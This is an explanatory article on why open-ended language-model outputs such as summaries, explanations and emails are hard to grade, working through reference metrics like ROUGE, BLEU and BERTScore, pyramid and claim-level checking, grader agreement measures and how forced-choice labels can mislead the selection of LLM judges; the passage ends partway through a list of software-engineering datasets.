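# Why open-ended outputs of language models are hard to evaluate

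## What is an open-ended output, and how can it be graded?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This procedure is called next-token sampling. The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start, usually a question or an instruction, and the output is the text that the model adds.

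People use language models to summarise documents, explain ideas and draft emails, and anyone who builds or buys such a tool needs a way to tell whether its outputs are good. The usual method is to run the tool on a set of inputs, grade the outputs and add up the grades. Grading is trivial for some tasks, but for others it takes most of the effort in an evaluation.

### Closed and open-ended tasks

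A closed task has an answer that a simple procedure can check. If the task is to add 457 and 3, the only correct output is 460. On a multiple-choice test, a script compares the chosen letter with an answer key. Writing code is a less obvious example, since programmers can solve the same problem in many ways. But a script can grade the code without anyone reading it, by running it on inputs with known results and counting the matches. Hashimoto (2025) lists this as a nice feature of code in *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on language processing.

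Mechanical grading can still go wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test on which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%, partly because the grading script rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After people fixed this and other faults and ran the model inside less restrictive software, it scored 95%. Faults like these can be fixed, and everyone who runs the corrected script on the same outputs gets the same score.

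An open-ended output is a text that could acceptably be written in many different ways, such as a summary, an explanation or an email. Hashimoto says that open-ended tasks have thousands of acceptable answers instead of a few, probably too many for anyone to list, and that these answers are better or worse instead of simply right or wrong. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also mentions that objective grading criteria are hard to define for such tasks. This difficulty matters as much as the number of answers. Code can also be written in thousands of acceptable ways, but it is easy to grade because it can be run against tests, which isn't possible for a summary.

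Open-ended requests seem to make up most of what people type into chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort short English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. It classed 26,070 as allowing several valid answers and 8,817 as allowing only one. Human raters who looked at some of the open-ended requests saw room for three or more reasonable answers in 81% of their judgements, and for more than twenty in 35%. The raters did not always agree. For one request, one rater chose fewer than three answers and two others chose more than twenty. The study included only requests of up to 200 characters, so its counts leave out nearly all work on pasted documents.

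Many tasks are partly open-ended and partly closed. Jiang and colleagues classify a request for an email to Kathy as closed because the user specifies its required contents: thanks for her fast reply, confirmation that her invoice has arrived, and a promise of updates. They classify a request for an email to arrange a catch-up with a business contact as open-ended. This distinction is debatable, since the wording of the email to Kathy is still free, but a grader could at least check that it includes each required item. Similarly, an email about a delivery can be worded freely and still contain a date that a script can compare with the order records.

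Such checks are useful, but the hard part of evaluation is grading what they can't cover. Jurafsky and Martin cite a request for an essay on aluminium cans that must include the words "waste", "material" and "meal" and run to more than 30 sentences. A script can check the keywords and length instantly, but it would also pass a dreadful essay that met both requirements. In Anthropic's example of a refund for a frustrated customer, software therefore confirms that the refund went through and stayed within the permitted amount, while a language model grades whether the reply showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

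### One email and two summaries

Suppose a shop uses a language model to summarize each customer email in one line for its support staff. A customer writes that an order arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a replacement, not a refund. An employee has written the reference answer "Customer wants a replacement, not a refund, for a cracked lid". A reference answer is an example of a good output to compare other outputs with.

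The shop is testing two systems. One produces Summary A: "Buyer asks for a new unit because the top broke; money back is unwanted". The other produces Summary B: "Customer wants a refund, not a replacement, for a cracked lid". Summary A is correct, though a bit clumsy. Summary B gets the customer's request backwards, which is the one thing the support staff need to know, and anyone who acted on it would refund a customer who wanted a replacement.

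The email is a test case, one input on which the shop tries its systems. The prompt template is the fixed set of instructions the shop wraps around every email, such as "Summarise this message in one sentence". A system is one model combined with one prompt template, so changing either creates a new system. A run is one generation of an output by one system for one test case.

### Four ways of grading

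The cheapest way to grade outputs is to compare each one with the reference answer. People write the references once, and a program then scores each new output by its similarity to its reference. Jurafsky and Martin call such a score a proxy metric, because it stands in for the human opinion that the evaluator wants. In their example, people translate a set of Chinese sentences into English in advance, and a program counts how many tokens each machine translation shares with the human one. The method assumes that outputs closer to the reference tend to be better. This assumption can fail badly, as in the cracked lid example, where Summary B consists of exactly the same eleven words as the reference.

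Human scores need no reference answer. A person reads the email and the summary and grades the summary, often from 1 to 5. Many evaluators ask for a separate grade on each quality they care about, called a criterion, and give the graders a rubric, which lists the criteria and explains how to grade each one. For translation, Jurafsky and Martin suggest asking whether the English keeps the meaning of the original and whether it reads fluently. On a similar rubric, Summary B might get a 5 for fluency and a 1 for accuracy. The result is an absolute score, which the shop can average over many emails or compare with a minimum. But this works only if the graders know enough to spot the errors and mean roughly the same thing by a 3. Hashimoto warns against comparing human scores from studies that were conducted differently, even when the studies are supposed to grade the same qualities.

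In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two outputs for the same test case and picks the better one. Over many test cases, these choices give a win rate, such as system A beating system B on 63 out of 100 emails. People find this easier than scoring because they don't have to decide whether a decent summary deserves a 3 or a 4, and according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), graders often agree more with each other as a result. This relies on graders sharing an idea of what "better" means, such as faster to read or safer to act on. A win also doesn't show that an output is good. If Summary B were compared with a summary that said the customer wanted to close an account, one of the two would still win.

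The remaining way is to use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another model's output. The shop puts the customer's email, the summary, the rubric and an instruction to return a grade into a prompt, and the judge generates the grade as it would any other text. This changes who does the grading but leaves the form of the grade open. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), an LLM judge can score outputs on a rubric or choose between two outputs, with or without a reference answer. LLM judges appeal because they are cheaper and faster than human graders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough figures from earlier studies of $10 to $50 per thousand outputs and a wait of hours for an LLM judge, against $1,000 or more and a wait of days for human graders. Using a judge assumes that its grades match those of a competent person, and both Jurafsky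 and Martin and the international guide recommend checking this against human grades on a sample.

### What the grades are for

The right grading method depends on the decision the grades must support. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science puts defining an evaluation's purpose before all other steps, because the purpose affects everything from which test cases to choose to how to report results.

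A shop choosing between two systems only needs to know which is better, and pairwise comparison measures that directly. The comparison is fair only if both systems face the same test cases and the same graders apply the same rubric to both. Whether both models should also get the same prompt depends on the shop's goal. If the shop has settled on one prompt template, it should use that template for both. If it wants to know the best each model can do, a prompt that suits one of them badly will give a misleading result, and the guide allows evaluators to adapt the prompt to the model.

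Deciding whether a system is good enough to release requires an absolute standard. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day, and one system gets the customer's request wrong in 100 of them and the other in 40. The second system is clearly better, but comparing the two can't settle whether the shop should accept mishandling 40 customers' requests a day. An average can also hide the most important cases, such as a summary that omits a report of an injury, so evaluators who are worried about risk may look at the worst results instead of the mean.

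Test cases used to decide whether to release a product have to resemble the product's real work. *AI Evals*, an online guide to testing AI products, gives the example of software that cancels orders. A useful test would check whether the software picked the correct order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, is little evidence that it will do either. Buyers face the same problem when they rely on somebody else's results. NIST, the US standards agency, expects well-run benchmark tests to inform purchasing decisions but accepts that automated tests cannot serve every purpose.

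The third purpose is to notice when a system has become worse. The shop may reword its prompt template to fix one complaint and break something else, or the company that provides the model may replace it with a new version. To catch such problems, the shop can keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them after every change. Anthropic recommends using tasks the system already handles, with a pass rate close to 100%, so that any clear drop indicates a problem. Tests of new abilities should start with a low pass rate, and can join the fixed set once the system passes them reliably. The grading must also stay the same. If the shop switches to a different LLM judge between March and June, the average score may fall even though the summaries are as good as before.

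Open-ended outputs make all of these decisions harder, for three reasons. First, there is no single right answer, so the shop has no answer key, and sensible people may grade the same summary differently. Second, the same prompt can yield different outputs, so one system may produce something like Summary A on Monday and something like Summary B on Tuesday, and its scores change too. Third, the number of judgements multiplies with every model, prompt template and criterion. Three models, four templates and five criteria make 60 judgements for each test case, or 6,000 for a hundred emails. Attempts to deal with the first two problems add even more. If the shop has three people grade every output because it does not trust one person's opinion, the 6,000 judgements become 18,000. If it also generates every summary five times to see how much the results vary, they become 90,000.

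## Why can a summary not be marked against a reference answer?

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, but researchers can write reference answers and score each output by its closeness to them. They have graded summaries this way for more than twenty years. *References Matter* (2025) found one such measure, ROUGE, in 79% of the summarisation papers it surveyed from recent conferences. ROUGE takes very little compute, but it gives full marks to the wrong summary of the cracked-lid email.

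### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. The program ignores capitals and punctuation, and it counts a repeated word only as often as the word occurs in both texts. Dividing the number of shared words by the length of the output gives precision, the share of the output that matches the reference. Dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall, the share of the reference that turns up in the output. The F1 score combines the two:

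F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a little algebra this becomes:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference)

The shop's reference, "Customer wants a replacement, not a refund, for a cracked lid", has 11 words. Summary B swaps "refund" and "replacement" but uses the same 11 words, so its F1 is 22/22 = 1.00. Summary A ("Buyer asks for a new unit because the top broke; money back is unwanted") has 14 words and shares only "for" and "a" with the reference, so its F1 is 4/25 = 0.16. Even those two matches are accidental, since "for" introduces the lid in the reference and the new unit in Summary A.

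The formula uses only the number of matching words and the lengths of the two texts. It doesn't account for word order, so any rearrangement of the reference scores 1.00, even if it is gibberish. It doesn't account for meaning either, so replacing "customer" with "buyer" lowers the score as much as replacing it with "giraffe".

Scores based on longer sequences take some account of word order. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, of which the reference has ten. The swap in Summary B breaks only two of them, "replacement not" and "refund for", because both nouns still follow the word "a", so the score is 8 out of 10, or 0.80. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, which here is nine of the eleven words. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) had proposed a similar score for machine translation, which combines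 the precision of sequences of one to four words and penalises outputs that are too short.

| Measure | Summary A (correct) | Summary B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| BLEU | 0.00 | 0.43 |

### How the scores compare with human grades

The cracked lid is a worst case, and judging a measure on one sentence is unfair. Papineni and colleagues wanted BLEU to match human opinion only on average over a whole test set. A system that outputs "East Asian economy" loses marks if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but they expected such losses to even out between systems, provided that the references came from several translators with different styles. The same defence applies to ROUGE, since a few absurd scores do little harm if it ranks systems as people do over a hundred articles.

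Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, checked whether automatic scores rank summarization systems the way experts do. Three experts and five crowd workers graded summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems from 2017 to 2019. Each grader gave every summary a grade from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers then ranked the systems by the experts' grades and by each automatic score, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

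The Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 scores and expert ratings was 0.25 for coherence and 0.41 for relevance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.25 means that ROUGE-1 and the experts put about 63% of pairs of systems in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. ROUGE-L's tau for coherence was 0.07, which is barely better than chance. The test also favored ROUGE, because it used eleven references for each article, and most datasets have one.

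The result for consistency looks better, at 0.53 for ROUGE-1, but it probably overstates how well the method works. A measure of how much text a system had copied from the article in long stretches reached 0.65 without using any reference. Most of the systems copied heavily, and copied sentences are rarely false, so ROUGE may have measured copying rather than accuracy.

Part of the problem was the quality of the references. The dataset's original references were the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail had printed beside their articles, joined into a paragraph. One ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news". The experts gave these references 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article got 4.16 and 4.14.

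In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to grade summaries by ten language models, along with the references, for 100 articles from each of two news datasets. In the dataset built from BBC articles, the reference is the bold sentence that opens the article. The raters judged only 37% of these references faithful to the article, against 97% of the summaries by the best model, an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Part of the gap may come from the dataset's design, which removes the opening sentence from the article, so that a fact stated only there looks invented. On this dataset, the systems that people found more faithful tended to get lower scores on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference (Kendall's tau of −0.27).

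The researchers paid freelance writers $4 per article for better references. Raters judged 93% of a sample of the new summaries faithful, and when they served as the ROUGE-L references for the BBC articles, the metric's correlation with the human grades became much more positive. But when six people compared the freelancers' summaries with the model's, they liked the two equally overall, even though the model copied long stretches from the article and the freelancers paraphrased. If the freelancers' summaries were the references, the model would score lower on word overlap because of a difference in style that readers didn't mind.

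### More references, or a comparison of meanings

An obvious fix is to collect several references, so that more of the acceptable wordings match. Suppose a second employee summarises the cracked-lid email as "Buyer asks for a new item, no money back; lid arrived broken". Summary A shares seven words with this reference and scores 14/26 = 0.54. Some versions of ROUGE keep each summary's best score over all references, which raises A from 0.16 to 0.54 but leaves B at 1.00, however many references are added. Averaging the scores is fairer, since B scores only 6/23 = 0.26 against the new reference, but B still averages 0.63 and A only 0.35.

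*References Matter* tested how many references are needed to evaluate summaries, using three datasets in which several people had summarised each document. When the researchers scored each human summary against the others, the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100, so even good summaries scored low against one another. The researchers then ranked summarisation systems using a randomly drawn set of references, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per document, the rankings from ROUGE and BLEU often changed with the draw on two of the datasets. They were stable on the third, where summaries could have at most 75 characters. In the dataset with the most systems, the best-match version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as a newer measure, BERTScore, was with one.

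A stable score can still be inaccurate. In the same study, three graduate students graded summaries by four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, of 48 documents of twelve kinds, including news. The automatic scores correlated weakly or not at all with the students' grades of individual summaries, and extra references didn't help. The sample is small, but the scores had matched human grades better on the pre-2020 systems from *SummEval*, which fits an older finding that the correlation weakens as outputs improve. The students also often graded the models' summaries above the human-written references, so a reference could no longer be assumed to be the better summary.

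In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators still rated human reference summaries above those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. They rated the references below GPT's and Claude's summaries on coherence. Scoring a summary by its closeness to those references would therefore reward better content but also less coherent prose.

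Another option is to have a language model write the references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) did this because the scraped references were so poor. This costs little and may well be better than using clickbait, but the score then measures how closely a summary resembles what one model would write, and models vary less in how they summarise than people do.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) addresses the wording problem more directly by comparing embeddings instead of looking for exact matches. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a token from the token and its surroundings, and tokens with similar uses get similar lists. The program pairs each token in the output with the most similar token in the reference, and each token in the reference with the most similar token in the output. It then combines the average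 similarity in each direction into an F1 score. Summary A therefore gets credit for "buyer" because it is close to "customer".

But "refund" is also close to "replacement", since customers ask for both after a bad delivery, and a method that rewards closeness in use may not separate them. This problem is more serious in medicine. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote conclusions from sets of medical studies, once with the real findings and once with the findings negated. BERTScore gave Gemini Flash 2.5 an average of 0.855 for conclusions from the real evidence and 0.845 for conclusions from the negated evidence. For four of the six model set-ups, the false conclusions scored slightly higher, though all these differences are within the margin of error. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) had GPT-4o make every sentence of some reference summaries false by changing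 a few words, and the BERTScore and ROUGE-L scores hardly fell. The edits were deliberately small, but so are the errors in an otherwise good summary.

BERTScore also does not track human grades reliably. In the *SummEval* data, its tau for consistency was −0.19 when the score was computed as precision and 0.66 when it was computed as recall. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which compared 14 automatic measures on seven datasets, found a tau of 0.52 between BERTScore and accuracy for scientific papers and −0.46 for government reports, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

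### Weighting the content

In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau of Columbia University compared the facts in summaries instead of the texts themselves. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* describes their pyramid method, which starts with several human summaries of the same material. An annotator splits them into content units, which are statements no longer than a clause, and groups those with the same meaning, even if their wording differs. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In their example, four people summarised news reports on the Lockerbie bombing. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit has weight 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, 1991, so that unit has weight 3.

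To score a new summary, the annotator finds its units, adds up their weights and divides by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could have reached:

pyramid score = total weight of the units in the summary / highest possible total for that many units

Suppose four of the shop's employees summarise the cracked-lid email. All four mention that the customer wants a replacement (weight 4), three mention the cracked lid (weight 3) and two mention that the customer doesn't want a refund (weight 2). Summary A contains all three units and scores 9/9 = 1.00. Summary B also makes three statements, but only the cracked lid appears in any employee's summary, so it scores 3/9 = 0.33. This method ranks the right summary higher, which the methods above failed to do.

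Every step requires human labour. Someone has to write the summaries, split them into units, and recognise that "the top broke" and "a cracked lid" are the same unit. Nenkova and Passonneau themselves called the work laborious.

A pyramid also needs to be built from several summaries for its scores to be stable. Nenkova and Passonneau used pyramids built from nine summaries as the standard. When they compared two other summaries using a pyramid built from only one, the result was wrong by that standard 35% of the time. With a pyramid built from five, the error rate fell to 10%. They recommended using four or five summaries for each set of documents.

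A fact's weight is also only the number of people who included it. Suppose the customer mentions having cut a finger on the lid, and one of the four employees includes this. The injury gets weight 1. Summary A, which leaves it out, still scores 1.00, while a summary that gives the injury instead of the unwanted refund scores 8/9 = 0.89. Which summary is better depends on whether the shop cares more about refunds or injuries, and the weights don't measure that. The weights also depend on whose summaries are counted. One summary of reports on a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a pyramid of three summaries and 0.52 against one of nine, because the larger pyramid gave more weight to facts it had left out, such as the president's part in ending a strike. Nenkova and Passonneau accepted this, arguing that no representation of a text's content can be the correct one because summarisers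 differ in their knowledge and goals.

Modern versions automate the work but still require a decision about which facts matter. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes a method that NIST used in 2003 to grade answers to questions, in which an assessor listed the relevant facts, called nuggets, and labelled each one vital or okay. Language models can now draft the list and the labels. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes one setting of a recent NIST evaluation in which assessors still edited the drafts and adjusted the importance of the nuggets. Without such edits, the model's labels determine which facts count as vital.

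### Summaries, explanations and emails

What matters in a summary depends on what its reader needs to do. From the same email, the support desk needs to know that the customer wants a replacement, the packaging team needs to know that the lid cracked, and whoever handles safety needs to know about the injured finger. A reference summary written for the support desk would leave out what the other two need. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) therefore proposes a reader-centred way to evaluate summaries. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had similarly suggested, after their raters disagreed over style, testing summaries within a particular application, where it is clearer what users value.

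A good explanation depends on what its reader already knows. If a customer asks why the lid cracked, "the polymer was below its glass transition temperature" may be a complete answer for a materials engineer, but it would be useless to most customers, who would need to hear that some plastics turn brittle in the cold and snap instead of bending. The engineer would find that second answer thin, though both could be true. A reference answer works even less well here than it does for a summary, because the missing information is what the reader knows, and that isn't in any source document. A pyramid doesn't help much, since a good explanation for a beginner needs extra steps that an expert's version should leave out.

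Getting the facts right may be the easy part of writing an email. A shop's reply to a customer about a damaged item is meant to arrange a replacement and perhaps keep the customer's business, and it has to suit the relationship. "A new one is on its way, sorry about that!" would be fine for a first small mishap, but the same reply could lose the account of a wholesale buyer who has reported cracked lids three times. No single reference answer can serve for both cases, even though the promised action is the same.

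### Where references work

References work better when the task fixes most of the content, as in translation, where the source sentence determines what the translation has to convey. Papineni and colleagues used BLEU to score three commercial translation programs and two human translators on about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories. BLEU ranked all five in the same order as human judges did, even when each story had only one reference, drawn at random from four translators. Most of the gaps were wide, but BLEU also matched the judges' order for two programs that were close.

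BLEU scores mean little on their own. One human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four, out of a maximum of 1, so BLEU cannot serve as an absolute standard for release.

More surprisingly, comparison with a reference also works for exams that have model solutions. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, BLEU and ROUGE correlated at about 0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the grades that people gave to 45 solutions without knowing who had written them. Similarity of sentence embeddings correlated at only 0.32. The graders also marked against the reference solution, so some agreement was inevitable. But marking against a reference suits this task because a legal answer is supposed to cite certain rules and apply them in a certain way, often in set terms.

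References also work for individual facts, such as the delivery date in an otherwise free-form email, and they can help a grader who is allowed to depart from them. A person comparing Summary A with the shop's reference can see that both contain the same request, and would pass the summary despite its different wording. An LLM judge can use a reference in the same way, with varying success.

### Checking a text claim by claim

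One possible objection is that all these difficulties come from comparing whole texts. On this view, any output could be split into single claims, each either true or false, which a grader could check against the source without a reference answer.

In this popular and fairly simple method, a language model splits the output into atomic claims, each of which makes one point and can stand alone. A second step compares each claim with the source and labels it as supported, contradicted or not supported. The share of supported claims is the factual precision. Summary A makes three claims, all supported, and scores 3/3. Summary B also makes three, but only the one about the cracked lid is supported, so it scores 1/3. The method correctly ranks A above B without needing a reference summary.

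Splitting a text into claims also seems to work well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. They found one claim that misstated the original and three that the model had failed to extract. The sample is small and the texts were factual, covering people, science and geography, but this is a much better record than any similarity score has.

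*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the score depends on how finely the model splits a summary into claims. If "the customer wants a refund, not a replacement" counts as one claim instead of two, Summary B's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Padding raises the score even more. If B also said that the customer placed an order, that it arrived and that the customer then wrote to the shop, four of its six claims would be supported, but it would be no safer to act on.

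A more basic problem is that precision ignores omissions. The summary "The lid was cracked" contains one claim, which is correct, so it scores 100%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore adds recall, the share of the relevant facts that the output covers, and weights the facts by importance. With the employees' weights of 4, 3 and 2, "The lid was cracked" has a recall of 3/9. This correction is sensible, but as with the pyramid, somebody has to supply the list of facts and their weights. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), a language model does this by labelling each fact as vital or okay.

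A summary can be wrong even when each of its claims is true, because it can misstate how the claims relate. Suppose the shop offered a refund and the customer asked for a replacement instead. A summary might read, "The customer asked for a replacement, and the shop offered a refund instead." Both claims are true, but the summary wrongly implies that the shop refused the customer's request, when the customer had turned down the shop's offer. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) built a test from texts in which each claim is correct but the story is false, using recaps of television series and summaries of books.

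The checking step is also flawed. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with a logically equivalent negative. The scores from every automatic checker it tested changed to some degree, and one checker's scores dropped sharply on legal texts. Better models may well fix this, but they can't fix the omission problem, because even perfect fact-checking doesn't show which facts a particular reader needs.

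Much of what makes an explanation or an email good is also separate from the claims it makes, such as its tone. Suppose a shop writes to a customer, "We have sent a replacement. You will not receive a refund." Both statements are true and match what the customer asked for, yet the reply sounds like a rebuke. The shop could add a yes-or-no question to its checks about whether the email is considerate. The grade would then look like a fact, but a person or a model would still have to judge the tone, and two careful people may disagree.

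## Why do careful people grade the same output differently?

Suppose the shop asks ten employees whether its reply to the customer with the cracked lid is considerate: "We have sent a replacement. You will not receive a refund." Six say yes and four say no. Evaluators usually record the majority's answer, "yes", as the correct grade, which researchers call a gold label. When people grade on a scale, the gold label is often the median of their grades.

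Using a gold label is convenient, but it means counting the four employees who said no as wrong. They may have made a mistake, but they may also have understood "considerate" differently, or thought both answers were fine and ticked one because the form required it. How the shop should handle the disagreement depends on which of these happened.

### Five causes of disagreement

Carelessness is the simplest cause. A tired grader could easily miss the swapped words in Summary B and pass it, but would correct the grade as soon as someone pointed them out.

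Careful people sometimes grade an output differently because it is ambiguous. Suppose a model summarizes a customer's email as "Customer wants a replacement for a cracked lid." This may mean that the customer wants a new lid or a whole new product. If the email asks for a whole new product, a grader who thinks the summary means a lid will fail it, and a grader who thinks it means the whole product will pass it.

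Careful people can grade a clear output differently because the criterion is unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* defines a task as vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". "Considerate" is also poorly defined. One employee may take it to mean polite and another quick to read, and a two-sentence reply does much better by the second standard.

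Graders can also agree on what the text and the criterion mean but still differ on principle. Suppose two employees both think a considerate reply treats the customer with respect. One believes respect means stating plainly what the customer won't get, while the other finds it disrespectful to refuse a refund to someone who never asked for one. Explaining the criterion again won't settle this, because neither has misunderstood it.

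Finally, the grading form can cause disagreement. An employee may find the reply curt but efficient, and think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers. If the form accepts only one, the employee has to pick, and a colleague with the same opinion may pick the other. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one grade is reasonable, and "forced choice" for a form that accepts only one.

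### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two graders give the same grade is a misleading measure of agreement when most outputs are good, because graders who pass most outputs will often agree by chance. Suppose two employees check the same 100 summaries. Each passes 90 of them, and they agree on 84. If each had passed 90% of the summaries at random, both would pass a given summary with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree on about 82 of the 100 without reading any of them.

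Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The employees both passed 82 summaries and split on 16. Kappa is low because each of them failed ten summaries, but only two were the same. This matters if the point of grading is to catch bad summaries, because the employees mostly disagree about which ones are bad.

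A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each grade is. If each employee had passed half of the summaries and they had still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. A low kappa can therefore result partly from having few bad outputs in the set, so comparing kappas from sets with very different pass rates is risky.

Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way but starts from disagreement:

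alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It can handle any number of graders. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. For the two employees it is 0.12, almost the same as kappa. A negative value means graders agree less often than chance would predict.

Both measures show how much graders disagree, but not why. Two careless graders can have the same kappa as two thoughtful graders with different principles.

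### How a forced choice hides what graders think

Guerdan and colleagues built a model to separate some of these causes. It starts with a grader's response set, which is every grade the grader considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only Yes, only No, or both.

Suppose that 30% of graders would accept only Yes for the shop's reply, 30% would accept only No and 40% would accept both. The form allows one answer. Graders who accept only one answer will give it, so the result depends on the 40% who accept both:

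share answering Yes = 0.30 + 0.40 × (share of those accepting both who pick Yes)

Suppose 30% of graders would pick Yes, 30% would pick No, and the other 40% think either answer is acceptable. If a quarter of that last group picks Yes, 40% of all graders say Yes. If three quarters do, 60% say Yes, and the gold label changes from No to Yes although nobody's opinion of the reply has changed. The order of the boxes on the form might be enough to cause this change.

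An evaluator who sees only which boxes graders ticked can't tell how much the graders disagree. If 40% tick Yes, the graders may be deeply split, with 40% accepting only Yes and 60% accepting only No. Or there may be no disagreement at all, because every grader accepts both answers and 40% happened to tick Yes.

An earlier draft of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), has a fuller model that includes mistakes. It distinguishes the response set that a grader would consistently give when working carefully from the one that the grader actually reports. The whole model is:

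observed grades = F × E × response sets

"Response sets" lists the share of graders who hold each set. Table E gives the probability that a grader with one response set reports a different one by mistake, and table F gives the probability that a grader with each reported set ticks each box. In the example where 40% say Yes, suppose that a tenth of those who accept only No skim the reply and report Yes. That moves 3% of all graders and raises the share saying Yes to 43%. With these made-up numbers, the forced choice could move the result by 20 points, far more than carelessness does.

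The model treats all graders of the same output as equally likely to slip and as resolving their doubts in the same way. This is surely too simple, because some people say no whenever they are unsure. Guerdan and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail in practice. But dropping it would only make the ticked boxes harder to interpret.

### How this affects the choice of an LLM judge

People usually choose an LLM judge by having several candidates grade outputs that already have gold labels and picking the one that matches those labels most often. This procedure can select the wrong judge if the labels depend partly on which option undecided graders happened to choose.

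In the example of the shop's reply, 70% of the human graders accept Yes (30% + 40%) and 70% accept No. Suppose a quarter of the 40% who accept both tick Yes, so the gold label is No. One candidate judge accepts only No in every run, so it matches the gold label perfectly. Another accepts Yes in 70% of runs and No in 60%, very close to the human figures, but it counts as wrong because it ticks Yes when it has to choose.

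Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the shares directly, by squaring the difference for each answer and adding the squares. The judge that always says No has an error of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while the other has an error of 0² + 0.1² = 0.01. The second judge therefore does better on this measure, although it did worse when scored against the gold label.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on eleven grading tasks. They chose the best judge by each of several measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each chosen judge did the work evaluators would use it for. The judges chosen using forced-choice grades performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

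That figure is a worst case, and it rests partly on assumptions because the human graders in these datasets had given only one grade each, so the researchers didn't know their response sets. In their draft, Guerdan and colleagues repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how many people who had given a negative grade would also have accepted a positive one. They then tested the chosen judges on deciding which outputs to block and on estimating how common a property such as toxicity was.

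The draft also shows that models resolve doubt in very different ways. Each model gave both a single grade and a response set, ten times per output. When a model graded the fluency of a news summary from *SummEval* negatively, the chance that it would also have accepted a positive grade ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model. So two judges with the same response sets could still give considerably different single grades.

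Evaluators who already have forced-choice grades can still use them. In the draft's experiments, adding about 100 paired ratings, each made up of a forced choice and a response set, was enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. Comparing the full distribution of forced-choice grades, rather than only the majority answer, also worked nearly as well, as long as fewer than about 20 to 30% of negative grades came from people who would have accepted a positive one.

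### Clear cases and contested cases

One agreement score for a whole dataset can hide how unevenly the disagreement falls. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined this in three datasets from software engineering. The outputs in them are short texts and pieces of code, and several people had graded each one:

- 1,163 summaries of what a piece of code does, each with grades from three people for content, conciseness and fluency.
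- 400 commit messages, which are the notes that programmers attach to a change in their code. Six people graded how well each message described what had changed and why.
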